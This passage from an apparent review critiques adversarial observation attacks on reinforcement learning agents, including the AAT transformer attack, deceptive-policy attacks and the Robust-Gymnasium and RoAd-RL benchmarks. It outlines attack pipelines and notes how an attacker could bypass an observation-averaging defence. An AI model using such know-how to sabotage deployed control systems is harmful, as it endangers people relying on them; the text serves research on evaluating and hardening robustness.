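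PA-AD, from the same year, is an even closer match. Its published returns on agents from the same release are 160 on Hopper, −356 on HalfCheetah and −2,580 on Ant. The first two are close to the two-stage results, but on Ant PA-AD did far more damage. Perhaps the deceptive Ant policy calls for movements that the attacker can't make the victim copy, a problem that PA-AD's director can learn to avoid.

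The paper includes no defended MuJoCo agents, the agents for which the optimistic assumption is most likely to fail. An attack could not make a smooth policy, such as one trained with SA-PPO, match the deceptive policy closely.

### The cost of the deceptive policy

The paper gives 1,000 training steps for each first-stage deceptive policy on MuJoCo, compared with 1 million on Atari. The MuJoCo figure more likely counts PPO updates than environment steps. A single full episode takes 1,000 environment steps, which is far too little for PPO to learn to run backwards, and the deceptive policies used the same hyperparameters as the victims. With a common batch size of 2,048 steps, 1,000 updates take about 2 million environment steps, as many as one SA-RL attacker uses on the smaller tasks.

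Qiaoben and colleagues trained five deceptive policies and attacked with the one with the median reward. On the estimate above, training the five took about 10 million steps per task, compared with 200 to 400 million for the 100 to 200 SA-RL attackers that Zhang and colleagues trained per agent. Reporting the median also avoids the advantage an attack gains when only the best of five runs is reported.

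Unlike an SA-RL attacker, a deceptive policy depends only on the task, so a tester can reuse it for every victim and every ε. Adding the two-stage attack to tests on a panel of 30 agents would therefore take little extra compute, even if it is rarely the strongest attack.

### An attack that learns from older attacks

He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, propose the Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer (AAT). A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, and this one chooses each perturbation from the recent history of states, actions and perturbations. The method works as follows:

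1. Run the victim under random noise and four existing attacks, and record 40,000 episodes.
2. Fit value functions to the recordings, and use them to estimate the advantage A of each perturbation, meaning how much better it serves the attacker than usual in that state.
3. Shrink large estimates, which are often errors, with the formula A / (1 + λ|A|). The result always stays between −1/λ and 1/λ.
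4. Train the transformer to output a perturbation, given the history and the advantage. It looks at the last 5, 10 and 20 steps separately and combines the three results.
5. During the test, predict the highest advantage available in the current state, and have the transformer output a matching perturbation.

He et al. argue that older learned attacks fall short because they ignore previous perturbations. Theory gives little support for this, because the worst-case attacker needs only the current state when the victim is fixed and has no memory. AAT's victims see a stack of four recent images and have no other memory, so giving the attacker 20 steps of history should add little. If AAT is stronger, the more likely reason is that it searches better.

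AAT also depends on the quality of the recorded episodes it learns from. On the Atari game Seaquest, the team trained it on episodes in which random perturbations had removed less than half the reward. The resulting attack lowered a DQN agent's score only from 2,385 to 2,326. Any count of the training AAT needs should therefore include the older attacks that produced its data. At 1,000 steps per episode, 40,000 episodes would be 40 million steps.

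### AAT's budget and its continuous-control tests

AAT may change the whole stack of images by an L2 norm of up to 1.5 in Atari and in the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks that also runs on MuJoCo. In the control tasks, the stack holds four colour images of 84 × 84 pixels, or 84,672 numbers. A change of 1.5 spread evenly across them alters each number by about 0.005, or 1.3 brightness levels out of 255 if the pixel values run from 0 to 1. This budget has no useful equivalent for a Hopper's 11 sensor readings.

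The printed algorithm adds each perturbation to the image without clipping it, and the training loss only penalises the perturbation's length. The paper reports that several rival attacks produced a higher mean squared error than AAT. For images of one size, this error is the squared L2 length divided by the number of pixel values, so the attacks evidently used perturbations of different lengths. Larger perturbations would favour the rivals, but the attacks still had no common budget that each could use in full.

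The attacks also differ in timing. Three of the baselines (Skip, S-T and EDGE) depend on finding critical steps to attack, while AAT attacks at every step. This difference doesn't affect the claim about reward-based attacks, which also act throughout the episode.

The control results compare the attacks only in charts, with averages over 10 runs. The tables in the appendix cover variants of AAT itself. They show how strongly its settings affect the result on Hopper, where the victim used the D4PG training algorithm:

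| History windows (steps) | Victim's return |
|---|---|
| 2, 4, 8 | 629.8 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 583.1 |
| 5, 10, 15 | 235.6 |
| 5, 10, 20 (the default) | 118.3 |
| 8, 16, 32 | 108.7 |

Changing only the longest window from 20 steps to 15 doubles the victim's return. He and colleagues compared window lengths, growth rules, numbers of windows and loss functions on the same tasks they used to test the attack, but they describe no similar search for the baselines. One badly chosen setting alone could have made a baseline lose by far more than 3%.

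### Is 3% more than noise?

The paper's abstract claims only that AAT "matches or surpasses" the main baselines. The introduction adds that AAT outperforms the existing reward-based attack baseline by about 3%, but doesn't explain the calculation. Readers can check this against the Atari tables, which list returns for six games, with four victims per game, each trained with a different algorithm.

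One way to measure AAT's lead on each victim is to take the return under the strongest of the four reward-based rivals, subtract the return under AAT, and divide by the clean return. When the attacks have access to the victim's weights, the lead averages 2.7 percentage points over the 24 victims, which is close to the claimed lead. More than 60% of it comes from one game, Chopper Command, and without that game the average lead is 1.2 points.

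The victims within one game are not independent, so it is safer to estimate uncertainty from the per-game averages. The average leads on the six games are 10.0, 2.8, 2.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 points, and their mean has a 95% confidence interval from about −1.3 to 6.6. This interval includes zero, so a lead of 3% is within the uncertainty, even before counting the variation from retraining attackers and victims.

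This calculation compares AAT with the best of four rivals each time, so AAT's average lead over any single rival would be larger. On some victims, the gap is also far too large to be due to chance. The Breakout agent trained with PPO scores 6.9 points under AAT and 34.3 under the best rival, with standard deviations of about 3 over 10 runs. On the DQN agent for the same game, the two-stage attack and AAT are effectively tied, leaving 6.42 and 6.56 points.

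When the gradient attacks are included in the comparison, AAT gives the lowest return on 14 of the 24 victims. The paper supports a claim that AAT is often the strongest attack on undefended Atari agents. It does not support a general improvement of 3%, and readers cannot use its tables to check the claim for continuous control.

The results on defended agents are also mixed. He and colleagues attacked 12 defended Pong agents, and AAT was the strongest attack on 8 of them. They left the two-stage attack out of that test, although it had been the strongest competing reward-based attack on half of the 24 undefended agents.

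The black-box results, in which the attacker trains on a substitute for the victim, appear to contain an error. For Seaquest, Qbert and Space Invaders, 98 of the 108 black-box averages equal the white-box averages to two decimal places. Another table in the appendix gives different values for the same tests of AAT. Under AAT, the Qbert agent trained with DQN scores 50.56 points in one table and 598.55 in the other. The results for these three games are not a reliable basis for ranking black-box attacks until the team corrects the tables.

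### What shared test suites standardise

Both papers had to set up their own baselines, which can make an attack look weak, as the Robust Sarsa result on Hopper shows. A shared suite could prevent this by supplying tested attack code and fixed conditions. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) say in *RoAd-RL* that they built their library because most studies use custom code with different budgets and metrics. Robust-Gymnasium, the 2025 benchmark described in the first section, covers far more tasks but has a different purpose.

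| | Robust-Gymnasium | RoAd-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | More than 60, including Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant | A lunar lander and a highway driving task |
| What it disturbs | Observations, rewards, actions and dynamics | Observations |
| Attacks | Random noise, changed dynamics, a language model, and an interface for others | FGSM, PGD and JSMA |
| Typical strengths | Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 or 0.15 | ε = 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05 in the example code |
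| Victims | New agents trained with PPO, SAC and various robust methods | Agents trained with DQN, PPO or SAC |
| Metrics | Mainly the return | Mean and median return, average of the worst episodes, area under the ε curve, early endings |

JSMA, the least familiar of these attacks, changes only the few readings that influence the policy most, two at a time by default.

### Robust-Gymnasium

Gu and colleagues run most of their experiments with the disturbance active during both training and testing. The agent learns to cope with it, so these results compare training algorithms. Comparing attacks requires the other mode, in which the agent trains normally and is disturbed only during testing. On HalfCheetah, PPO's return fell quickly as the noise increased, and fell most in this second mode. But Gaussian noise is unbounded, so a standard deviation of 0.1 doesn't correspond to any ε.

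The benchmark's own adversarial example uses a language model to perturb observations. The program sends the model the robot's current observation and the last two rewards, with instructions to revise the observation slightly within a stated range, and passes the answer to the agent. On Ant, this reduced PPO's return more than uniform noise between 0.2 and 0.8 did. But the range appears only in the prompt, and the printed code doesn't clip the model's answer, so the larger loss could come from larger perturbations. The uniform noise is also an unusual baseline because it always raises every reading.

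The team used the same seeds for every method, three for single-agent tasks and five for multi-agent tasks. Any attack algorithm can act as the adversary through the interface, so a researcher could add SA-RL or PA-AD. The researcher would still have to supply the victims, enforce ε and decide how long to tune each attack.

### RoAd-RL

RoAd-RL is closer to a test bench for attacks. It runs each attack at several values of ε and calculates each episode's seed from a fixed formula, so all attacks start from the same conditions. Mohan and colleagues tested combinations of its attacks and defences in 192 configurations. Some common defences reduced performance more than the attacks they were supposed to stop, while averaging recent observations worked consistently well.

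Three design choices limit these results. One is that the library bounds perturbations by their L∞ norm for policies with discrete actions and by their L2 norm for policies with continuous actions. At the same ε, the longest L∞ perturbation is 2.8 times as long as the longest L2 one on the lunar lander, which has 8 readings, and 5 times as long on the driving task, which has 25. A SAC agent could therefore look more robust than a DQN agent just because its attacker had a smaller budget.

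PGD's default of ten steps, each a tenth of ε, also leaves no room for a reversed step. Under the L∞ limit, a reading that starts at its true value moves the full ε only if all ten steps go in the same direction. If one step is reversed, the reading ends up 0.8ε from its true value.

The most serious limitation is that the attack code receives the policy but not the defence that processes the observation afterwards, so the attack can't adapt to the defence. The averaging defence takes the mean of the last three observations, which cuts a one-step perturbation to a third of its size. An attacker that knew this could hold the same perturbation for three steps and get its full effect, so the good results for averaging may not hold against such an attack.

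RoAd-RL also includes no learned attacks. Adding SA-RL, PA-AD or Robust Sarsa would require a training stage and a rule for how much to tune each attack, neither of which FGSM needs.

### Suites for other problems

RRLS, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite of 2024, tests agents under changed dynamics, not changed observations, so it can't be used to rank observation attacks. Gu and colleagues describe it as the only earlier benchmark designed specifically for robustness, with six continuous-control tasks based on MuJoCo. They also cite it for scoring agents by their worst or average performance across changed environments.

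ARB4WM (2026) is for agents that plan with learned world models, the same kind of agent that WMAttack targets. A ranking of attacks on these agents may not hold for a PPO policy that maps sensor readings directly to torques.

None of the four suites combines fixed MuJoCo victims, equal tuning for learned attacks and a maintained ranking of observation attacks. The agents that Zhang and colleagues released in 2021 come closest to fixed victims. Later papers attacked the same agents, so readers can compare a repeated SA-RL result with the original, as on Ant. For tuning, the best available example is the 2026 re-evaluation by Andam and colleagues, who published their search sizes and computing time.

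A useful suite could start from these two. It would need to include defended agents, clip every perturbation in its own code, and keep some victims private so that researchers couldn't tune their attacks on them. Its ranking would list the access and computing time each attack used. Its maintainers would also have to rerun older attacks whenever someone found better settings, since a ranking with outdated baselines would repeat the error in the Hopper table.
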